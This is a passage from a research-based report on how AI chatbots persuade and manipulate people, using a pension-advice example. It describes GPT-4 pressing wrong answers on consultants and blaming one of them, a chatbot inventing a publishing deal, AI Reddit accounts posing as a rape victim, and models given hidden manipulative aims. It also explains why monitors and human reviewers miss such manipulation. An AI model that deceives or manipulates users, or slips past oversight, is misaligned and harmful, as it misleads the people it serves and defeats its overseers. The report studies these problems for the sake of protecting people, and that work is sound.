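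The posts do not show which of these readings is right. People who were relieved to be rid of GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag, and a small group did much of the posting. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, and Wu's averaged about ten posts per account. Many protesters presumably knew that the model had a reputation for flattery, but they could have known this without knowing how it had affected them. The campaign's persistence does not prove much either, since both a sound judgement and a lasting effect of the product would survive eight months without it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports similar distress over a later model, so people may grow attached to any chatbot they use a great deal.

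An attachment is not worthless just because a product caused it. People love houses that an estate agent talked them into buying. A more useful question is whether users would have been just as attached if the model had been bad for them, which applies the tracking test to the users' approval. The April 2025 update offers a little evidence, because the users who tried the flattering version before its release seemed to like it. They were not the users who later protested, but their approval evidently did not depend on the model being honest with them.

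Losing GPT-4o hurt people, which is a reason to give them time and help to adjust, whatever caused their attachment. OpenAI currently promises software developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice of the February retirement. Users' grief is, however, weak evidence that the model had been following their reasons. Complaints that a newer model reasons badly, such as one quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), are easier to assess because anyone can compare the two models' answers.

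### Limits from outside the conversation

Law and public rules offer a standard that does not depend on what the user thinks, before or after the system has influenced them. A rule against inventing past investment returns applies whether a saver would be outraged by the lie or has come to trust the chatbot completely, and the chatbot cannot remove the rule by persuading the saver. Public limits can also protect people outside the conversation. Kuilman and colleagues consider assistants that negotiate contracts, each trying to get the most for its own user, and warn that some people could end up worse off as a result of everyone else's gains.

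Such limits mostly rule out certain actions, so they don't help the chatbot choose between two lawful funds. If they also set its goals, other people's priorities may override the user's. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that refuses to book a flight because the wishes of the majority outweigh the traveller's hurry. They write that the assistant might be under meaningful human control, but not the traveller's. They also worry that people could escape blame by saying that the assistant acted for the greater good. The people who write the rules include voters and officials, whom persuasive systems may also have influenced.

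Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing one version of the person. A system may influence someone only if every version of them it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Telling the saver what a fund charges would usually pass, since she would be glad to know whether or not she bought it. Frightening her would fail, because the version of her who opened the chat would object. But the test gives every version a veto, however strange that version is, so in Bob's case the system can pass only by leaving him alone.

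Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard is right in every case, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. The pension firm could do something similar by using each standard where it works best. Public rules would forbid false claims and appeals to fear. The chatbot could correct factual errors that the saver can check, without guessing at what a wiser version of her would value. It would record her aims at the start and, if they had changed before she bought, show her both versions and the messages in between. If she read all that and still wanted the firm's fund, she would get it, even though nobody could be sure how much the chatbot had influenced her.

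## Can people control a system that is persuading them?

A saver who suspects that a pension chatbot is steering her can discount its advice, change its settings or close the window. She can also prepare by learning how such systems work or by choosing one that will push her towards her own goals. Most of the evidence on whether any of this works comes from short, low-stakes experiments.

### Being told

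Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran an experiment with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to test whether telling people this makes a chatbot less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six exchanges, and rated it again. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused the information prompt from those experiments, which told the model not to reveal its purpose. Participants knew that the chatbot came from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone and could not adapt to the notice a participant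 had seen, because it had no information about which one it was.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

Both cards stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds. The more detailed card warned that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion and stated the position it would argue for. It also quoted those instructions, including the one to hide the attempt to persuade.

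Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But it told them very little, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

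Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The proposed explanation, from consumer research, is that people examine an attempt to persuade them for flaws only once they recognise it. The participants' answers fit this account. On seven-point scales, those who saw the fuller notice were 0.71 points more aware of the attempt and reported 0.49 points more arguing back in their heads. They also liked the chatbot less, though they were not significantly angrier.

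However, participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Someone who had not changed her mind might conclude afterwards that she must have been arguing back.

It is also unclear which part of the notice worked. A reader who learns of a chatbot's purpose and also learns that the campaign told it to hide that purpose has a separate reason to distrust the campaign. Participants who saw the fuller notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to support penalties against it. Savers might discount the pension chatbot's advice less if the firm openly told them that the chatbot favours the firm's own fund and had not ordered it to hide this.

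Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model and one style of persuasion, and they expect that people may stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. The notice's honesty also depends on the operator that writes it. Because everyone had to complete two exchanges, the experiment could not measure how many people would have refused to talk to the chatbot. Getting people to refuse may be the most useful thing a warning can achieve.

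Telling people beforehand may work better than telling them afterwards. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, readers were told only after they had chosen, and few changed their minds. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison, but it would be sensible for the pension firm to put its notice at the top of the chat.

Older research on nudges gives a different result. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all, and found that disclosing a nudge did not weaken it. People followed disclosed nudges slightly more often, by 0.12 standard deviations. This goes against the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 suggestion that nudges "work best in the dark".

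That small increase may not be real. One standard correction for unpublished studies removed it, another made it larger, and it did not appear in the studies that also included a group with no nudge. Some of the notices included a request to help the researchers, which could explain part of the increase. About 88% of the results concerned default settings, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

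Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may protect people from much of what it argues but do almost nothing to weaken the effect of its defaults. Suppose the pension firm preselects a contribution of £200 a month and explains that it did so to encourage saving. Changing the amount still takes the saver as much effort, and the explanation may make £200 look even more like expert advice. An argument, however, works only if she accepts it, and knowing what the chatbot is for gives her a reason not to.

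### Refusing and adjusting

A setting gives people control only if they can find it, it stays as they left it, and it does what they expect. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, a doctoral thesis by Fabbri (2026), examines all three conditions for recommender feeds under EU rules, beginning with a court case in Amsterdam.

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed that did not rely on a profile of the user, as EU law requires. The Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta, which owns both apps, because the option was hard to find and the apps returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. In October 2025 a court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once chosen. The judges thought that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. Meta changed the apps in January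 2026 for most users in the Netherlands, the only country the ruling covers.

Fabbri and three collaborators built their own feed of short YouTube videos to see what people do with better controls. Users could rate each video, use sliders to change the mix of topics, which was shown in a pie chart, or alter the algorithm itself, for instance by asking for more unfamiliar material. The Chinese platforms Douyin and Bilibili already have sliders for favourite topics, while Western platforms mostly let users react to individual videos or block keywords.

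Thirty-three people, nearly all in their twenties, watched ten rounds of ten videos. Although 27 of them wanted to use controls such as topic sliders, they used them less as the session went on. Highlighted suggestions in two of the middle rounds increased use, but it fell again when the suggestions stopped. The topic sliders were the second most popular control and also the most disliked, because some people found them too complicated.

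Fabbri concludes that having the controls made people feel empowered whether or not they used them much. The evidence is thin because the study had no comparison group without controls. If the conclusion is true, one drawback is that a company could earn its users' confidence with settings that hardly anyone uses.

A second study, with 20 YouTube users from the EU, found a gap between understanding the feed and changing it. Fifteen said they understood how the recommendations worked, and 13 felt able to influence them. But only nine thought the controls had helped them avoid videos they didn't want, and only eight thought they had seen more of what they did want. Seven said the feed had not changed as they expected. The participants were more positive about individual features, and 16 said separate "show more" and "show less" buttons made them feel more in control.

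A researcher guided ten of the 20 participants through the session. Seven of those ten gave mostly favourable answers to the general questions, compared with three of the ten who worked alone. The guidance may have helped them use the controls, or they may have been more polite with the researcher present. Both studies were small. Participants in both received an explanation of the controls at the start, so neither study shows whether people would have found them unaided. The feed also had no commercial purpose that conflicted with its users' wishes.

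The pension firm could offer a switch that stops the chatbot favouring the firm's own fund. If the switch reset with every conversation, the saver would have to remember it each time, even when she was most worried about money. To tell whether it worked, she would have to ask the same question with the switch on and off. Using the switch late can also leave earlier effects in place. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X who turned off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had shown them.

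Even a switch that works may cover only a small part of what the system influences. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the philosophical argument that AI can leave people with plenty of options on the screen while shaping which futures seem realistic or worth wanting, so that they drift or convert while appearing to choose. These terms come from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People drift when they slide into a future through inertia, and convert when they are pushed into new values. She contrasted both with opting, which means facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision and making it one's own.

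One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a place to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. He could presumably have closed the app at any time, but the chatbot's praise and promises had given him a reason to keep using it.

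In the pension case, the argument matters more for deciding whether to retire at 58 than for choosing between two funds. The chatbot might estimate a 90% chance that the saver's money will last. That could be a sound estimate, but it doesn't show whether she would like being retired, and its precision can make the question look settled. Ji wants systems to acknowledge such limits, fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and help repair what people lose when a recommended path fails. The argument rests on cases and philosophy rather than measurement, and parents, teachers and careers advisers also shape which futures people consider. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't cite the switch as proof that the saver is in control, though it gives no reason to remove the switch.

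### Learning to resist

Another approach is to train people before they encounter a persuasive system. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers, and picks which of two replies would earn a model more reward. Wrong answers make the score worse. Some exercises deal with persuasion, such as producing messages that encourage someone to lose weight, and the game shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

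The experiment included 274 adults in the United States. Some played the game, and the others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and one helped the participant book a hotel while marking certain hotels as "Featured". Persuasion counted as successful if the participant paid or chose a target hotel.

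Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. In terms of probability, if half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of players would have been. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Players were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, but the result depends on combining them.

One of those scenarios was a request from a real charity, so the game may have taught general wariness rather than judgement. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice to 100 savers and slanted advice to another 100, and 60 in each group follow it. A course that made everyone more suspicious might reduce both figures to 40, so 20 fewer people would follow the slanted advice, but 20 fewer would also follow the sound advice. A course that taught judgement might leave 58 following the sound advice and 30 following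 the slanted advice. Both courses would appear to succeed if an evaluator tested only the slanted advice.

Fan and colleagues see some signs of judgement. Among people who paid anything, players gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the game affected who refused, so the two groups of payers may have already been different. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did, which suggests that the game had not turned them against AI in general.

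The intent notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested raises the same doubt. They estimate that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, whatever the merits of each. The experiment measured how much people changed their views, not whether they had good reasons to.

Participants in the game experiment met the chatbot in the same session as their training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. Even with more training, a saver who understands how language models work would not know what the firm wrote in its chatbot's prompt. Sabour and colleagues' chatbots secretly steered participants towards harmful products, and those participants mostly found the chatbots helpful. The saver would need the firm's disclosure to know where to apply her training, and she could not weigh that disclosure properly without the training.

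### Choosing one's own persuader

People sometimes want to be persuaded. Someone may pay a coach to nag them, or put an alarm across the room because they know they will want to stay in bed. *Control, Personal Autonomy and Behaviour Change Technologies* (Nyholm, 2025) opens with a 2018 Apple Watch commercial in which a man on a sofa sees increasingly active versions of himself following messages such as "time to stand!" Nyholm interprets the advert as promising that the watch will give its wearer more control over himself.

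The theory of guidance control makes sense of that promise. Someone who asks for reminders has knowingly chosen what will influence them later, like a person who decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose the saver knows that she tends to sell her investments in a panic when markets fall. In a calm month, she asks a chatbot to argue with her the next time she tries to sell. For this to count as her own control, she should set the goal herself, in advance, and know the chatbot's methods. It might show her a note she wrote to herself and figures on past recoveries, but never invent a forecast. She must also be able to end the arrangement.

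Krpan and Urbaník (2021), in *From libertarian paternalism to liberalism*, propose a similar approach to public policy. Each person would choose which behaviour to change and which technology to use, instead of governments deciding which way to nudge people. A summary would explain how the method works, in which direction it influences behaviour and how good the evidence for it is. They imagine glasses that could hide chocolate from someone who wants to eat less of it, or show a worm crawling into it.

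The worm is a hard case because it is a false image that works through disgust. If a rival snack company had put it there, most people would readily call it manipulation. The wearer, however, asked for it and knows there is no worm. It still bypasses her reasoning when she reaches for the chocolate, but it does so to carry out a decision she reasoned about earlier. Whether that is enough probably depends on how well she understood what she was asking for.

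Bruns and colleagues found that defaults keep working when they are disclosed. This suggests that a notice may not protect people from defaults, but also that a saver could set a default for herself and still benefit from it. There is less evidence on newer technologies. Krpan and Urbaník report that virtual reality has changed behaviour in many studies, but mostly in laboratories, with an average of 34 people per condition and no follow-up beyond a week.

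The main objection is that persuasion a user asks for may also benefit whoever runs the system. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, a dissertation on for-profit health apps, points out that such an app can use the same data and targeting to serve its users or the company, so the conditions for empowering people largely overlap with those for manipulating them. The saver's arrangement has this problem if her pension firm runs it. The firm earns fees for as long as she stays invested, so a chatbot that talks her out of selling does what she asked and also what the firm wants. She cannot tell from one successful conversation whose goal the chatbot was following. She would learn more from whether it ever agrees that she should sell.

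Another worry is that people may come to depend on the system. Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024) reviewed research on apps meant to help people reach their own goals and noted that these often fail to produce lasting change and sometimes backfire. In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts blames this on designs that aim to keep people using the app rather than help them manage without it. Someone who stands up only when their watch prompts them is standing more, but has probably not gained much self-control. Owens and Cribb likewise conclude that wearable health devices bring limited gains in autonomy and may have drawbacks.

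Requiring an easy exit also conflicts with the reason for commissioning persuasion. If the saver can silence the chatbot with one tap, she will probably do so during the very panic she was worried about. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food, in Carroll and colleagues' example, raises the same problem. But someone who cannot leave such an arrangement would be held to last year's plans despite what she has learned since.

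A partial solution is to have separate rules for the chatbot's messages and for the saver's money. She could stop the messages at once, but any sale she ordered would wait until the next day. The arrangement would end after a year unless she renewed it. She would also need a way to skip the delay in an emergency, such as her mother suddenly needing care, without having to convince the chatbot that the emergency is real.

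## Can reviewers, monitors and tests catch harmful persuasion?

A saver who cannot tell whether a pension firm's chatbot is steering her may hope that somebody else is checking. The firm could ask employees to question the chatbot or read its conversations. The firm could also run software that flags suspicious conversations, or test the chatbot on volunteers before customers use it.

### Reviewers who argue with the system

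An obvious way to check a chatbot's advice is to ask the chatbot to justify it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants did this with GPT-4. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

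In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes three stages in which GPT-4's replies grew more insistent as the consultants pushed back. GPT-4 first answered questions with more statistics to support its recommendation. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and stressed how hard it had worked, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it combined more kinds of appeal, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data.

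A good analyst produces more evidence when challenged, so a model's firm defence of its answer is not in itself a fault. But a reviewer needs the model to defend good answers more firmly than bad ones. Suppose half of a model's recommendations are mistaken. If it stands by 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the mistaken ones, the reviewer learns nothing by arguing, because a recommendation that survives the argument still has a 50% chance of being sound. If it stands by only 30% of the mistaken ones, that chance rises to 75%. Walsh reports that GPT-4 kept pushing its suggestions even when they were wrong, but a count of tactics does not measure the difference between these two rates or how many consultants gave in.

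The study has other limits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the consultants worked on a single business case. Downes (2026), a writer on learning and technology, doubts that the case had a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. If he is right, some of the model's apparent stubbornness was reasonable disagreement. The 72 consultants were also only those who tried to check the model's work. The whole study had 244, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, so most may never have challenged the model.

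*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI models were more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, done research in advance and practised for hours. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length.

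That experiment did not test whether newer models accept correction. But it suggests that a reviewer who argues with a chatbot in the chat is at a disadvantage, because the chatbot can produce information faster than she can examine it. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. An employee of the pension firm who doubts a fee should check the fund's official documents instead of asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

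### When checking means redoing the work

Reviewers can easily catch some errors by looking up the facts, but other errors lie in what a text emphasises or leaves out. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this problem in British policing, where forces are considering language models for summarising intelligence and sorting incoming reports. An older risk-scoring tool gives an officer a number, which she can weigh against what she knows of the case, whereas a language model gives her a fluent written analysis of the kind she would otherwise have written herself.

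Relins and Birks argue that the officer can find a mistake in that analysis only if she already knows the right answer or works it out herself. If she can do that easily, she hardly needs the system. Otherwise, a proper check means repeating the work the system was supposed to save. The reasons the model gives for its conclusion may also have little to do with how it reached that conclusion. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of such models until there is enough evidence about how the models behave in police work.

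The argument is a little too strong, because checking a text often takes less time than writing it. An officer can confirm a quotation from a witness statement in a minute. The argument fits omissions better, because the officer has to read all the statements to notice that a summary leaves out the one witness who contradicts the rest. A reviewer of pension advice can quickly confirm a quoted fee, but she will notice that the chatbot never mentioned a cheaper fund only if she knows that the fund exists.

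Relins and Birks also suggest that more persuasive texts may be less reliable. They base this on the earlier finding that prompts and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those models had instructions to change political opinions, so the finding may not apply to a model asked for a neutral summary.

Reviewing also gets harder with repetition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. The user has to pursue her own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. After approving many harmless steps, people tend to stop paying attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Heavy use of automation may also erode the skills an overseer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983: the more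 a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research into automation and programming, so it is unknown how quickly a reviewer of persuasive conversations would tire. Some of their remedies would still be cheap to try. The pension firm could rotate its reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Because of anchoring, people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own, so a reviewer could read a saver's circumstances and write down which funds might suit her before looking at what the chatbot recommended.

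### What the Zurich researchers reviewed

A reviewer can read every message and still fail to protect the recipients. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-powered accounts to join discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

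According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system behind the accounts generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. In one version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

In an experiment that posted AI-generated comments on Reddit, a member of the research team reviewed every comment to ensure that nothing harmful or unethical appeared. In a statement published by the forum's moderators, the researchers also said that they had "manually reviewed each comment". Yet Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers presumably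 saw these false identities and allowed them.

A stricter reviewer could not have solved the main problem by rejecting comments, because the people receiving them had never agreed to take part. The researchers did not tell them about the AI because, they said, disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Consent depends on how an experiment or a service treats people, so a reviewer who sees only the messages cannot make up for its absence.

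The team had submitted its plans to an ethics committee, but that did not prevent this either. Swissinfo, a Swiss news service, reports that the committee received the Reddit study in April 2024 along with three other tests, none of which used AI bots. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

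In their summary, the researchers report that the AI's comments earned a delta in 18% of cases with personal details and 17% without them, compared with 3% for human comments. A version trained on the forum's successful comments earned one in 9% of cases. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that users later deleted, leaving 478. Users may also award a delta for a good argument without a lasting change of mind.

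Over the four months, no forum user raised a concern that an AI might have written the comments, so the researchers got no warning from the people being persuaded. In the pension firm's case, an employee could approve every sentence the chatbot wrote as accurate and polite while the firm still hid from savers that the chatbot favours the firm's own fund. Someone has to review the decision to hide this as well as the messages.

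### What automated monitors can see

Software can read every conversation, which employees cannot do. But serious problems are rare, so even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose the pension chatbot holds 100,000 conversations and 0.076% are seriously harmful, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in conversations with Claude. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 72 seriously harmful conversations and about 1,000 others.

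- Seriously harmful conversations: 76
- Harmful conversations flagged: 72
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999
- Share of flags that are correct: 72 ÷ 1,071, or about 7%

If each conversation takes five minutes to read, employees could read the flagged ones in about 90 hours instead of spending 8,300 hours on all of them. But only about one flag in 15 would be correct, so employees would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, under the conditions that produce approval fatigue.

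This example also assumes that a monitor can recognise harm from the text of a conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption with a dataset called PUPPET. They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging unnecessary spending. In others it had a hidden benevolent aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

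The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. That correlation was 0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The other eight correlations were between about −0.05 and 0.04.

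The detectors may still work as intended, since most are designed to recognise deceptive or manipulative language. A chatbot can use such language without convincing anyone, and it can change someone's views a lot with a calm, selective account that contains nothing a detector would flag.

Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. This worked better.

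| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average change predicted | Average actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 points | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |

GPT-4o underestimated how much people's beliefs changed, Gemini and Llama overestimated it, and DeepSeek's predictions were close to the true average. These results do not support, as a general claim, the statement in the paper's abstract that models systematically underestimate belief change. Giving the models details of the participant's background and personality did not consistently improve their predictions.

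Some of the correlation may come from each participant's first rating, which the models were also given, rather than from the conversation. Someone who starts near one end of a scale has more room to move away from that end than towards it. The predictions missed individuals' final ratings by 14 to 17 points on average, so a firm could not use them to decide whether one saver had changed her mind too much. It might use their average over thousands of conversations to notice that an update had made its chatbot more persuasive, provided the monitor's own errors stayed the same.

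A monitor that predicts belief change would also flag a chatbot for convincing a saver of the true fact that the state does not guarantee a fund. A manipulation detector would not flag that conversation, but it might flag a chatbot for inventing a deadline, which is wrong whether or not the saver believes it. The firm running the chatbot therefore has reason to use both kinds of monitor, along with a simpler program that compares every figure in the chat with the fund's official documents.

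Randazzo and colleagues also recommend "judge agents", language models that criticise the output of other models. A judge agent does not get tired, but it may share the blind spots of the model it judges. Developers have to be careful when using a monitor to filter out bad replies during training, since this sometimes led to subtler manipulation in experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues.

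### Tests before release

Monitors examine conversations that customers have already had. A test before release can find problems earlier, but only if it resembles the way people will use the product. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes the main methods, drawing on work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The cheapest is to check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone. A more realistic test puts the model in a long conversation with a simulated user. Developers can also hire experts to provoke bad behaviour, analyse chat logs after release, or run randomised trials with real people.

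Gausen says that developers rely mostly on the first two of these methods. Both are quick to repeat, but they examine only what the model writes, and its influence also depends on who reads it, for how long and in what circumstances. She describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to models that varied in how strongly they sought a personal relationship. Over the month, participants came to want the AI's company more but enjoy it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Questioning people straight after one conversation would have shown only the improvement in mood.

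In Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with real people. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to manipulate, while another had only the goal. A third group of participants used no AI and instead turned over information cards that also favoured one side.

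The finance experiment resembled the pension firm's situation. Participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a riskier one. After talking to the model or reading the cards, they divided it again. They could then invest a small bonus in the portfolio they had chosen, and thought they might double it or lose half.

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
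|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more opinions and won more agreement to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened existing opinions more often, with no other significant difference |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | Reversed more preferences |

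An AI model rated the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the persuading model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. Yet the instructions to manipulate did not significantly increase its effect on what people believed or did in the policy experiments.

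People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have turned to frightening arguments mainly when someone was already resisting, so the fear itself may not have put people off.

Counting manipulative replies shows how often a model tries to get around people's reasoning, which is objectionable even if the attempt fails. But a developer who halved the number of such replies could not assume that the model's influence had also halved, and would have to measure what people do to find out.

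A developer also cannot assume that a result in one setting holds in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but the cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiment, which complicates the comparison between topics. A model that influenced people as much as a slanted leaflet would appear to have no effect in this test. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they used invented funds and small sums of money.

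### What companies do with the results

Google DeepMind's safety process for new models now covers harmful manipulation. The company reported earlier results from this evaluation in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, a public summary of the model's properties, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2026 study added counts of manipulative cues and detailed results by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models, but that standards for testing it are still at an early stage.

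A reference in a model card does not commit a company to anything. For a test result to hold back a release, the company has to decide in advance which people it will test, what it will measure and how large an effect would make it delay or cancel the release. Otherwise managers have to judge an unfavorable result when the product is ready and customers are waiting, as OpenAI's managers did when testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

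A developer's test also cannot cover every operator's prompt. The AI company might find that its model rarely manipulates people under ordinary instructions, but the pension firm might then add the line about favouring its own fund. The firm would have to test the chatbot again with that line in place.

It is also unclear how well such experiments predict the effects of everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 21. Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy,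 because chatbots cannot force people to have such conversations.

That is good evidence against treating laboratory results as forecasts for politics. It is less reassuring about pensions, because savers open the pension chat to discuss pensions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the power AI shows in studies has not turned up in the real world at all. However, a shift of one percentage point would be almost impossible to see in the real world without a comparison designed to detect it.

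### How large a comparison has to be

As described earlier, the firm could measure the chatbot's effect by withholding it from some savers at random. The number of savers it needs in each group, *n*, is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that choose the fund. The figure 7.85 reflects the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The expression in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no choices vary by chance.

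Detecting a rise from 30% to 33% takes *n* = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ 0.03² = 7.85 × 0.4311 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 savers in each group. Small effects need far larger groups because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

| Rise in the share choosing the fund | Savers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | about 350 |
| 30% to 35% | about 1,370 |
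| 30% to 33% | about 3,760 |
| 30% to 31% | about 33,300 |

A small trial can be falsely reassuring. With 500 savers in each group, the firm would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the rise to 33%. It could then truthfully report that it found no significant effect, but it would probably have got that result whether or not the chatbot was steering people.

Harm that affects only a few people is even harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot raises the share from 30% to 33% only among recently bereaved savers, who make up 5% of customers. The firm would need 3,760 bereaved savers in each group, which would mean enrolling about 75,000 savers per group through ordinary recruitment. It could instead examine many kinds of customer in one smaller trial, but each extra comparison adds to the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one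 false alarm is about 64%.

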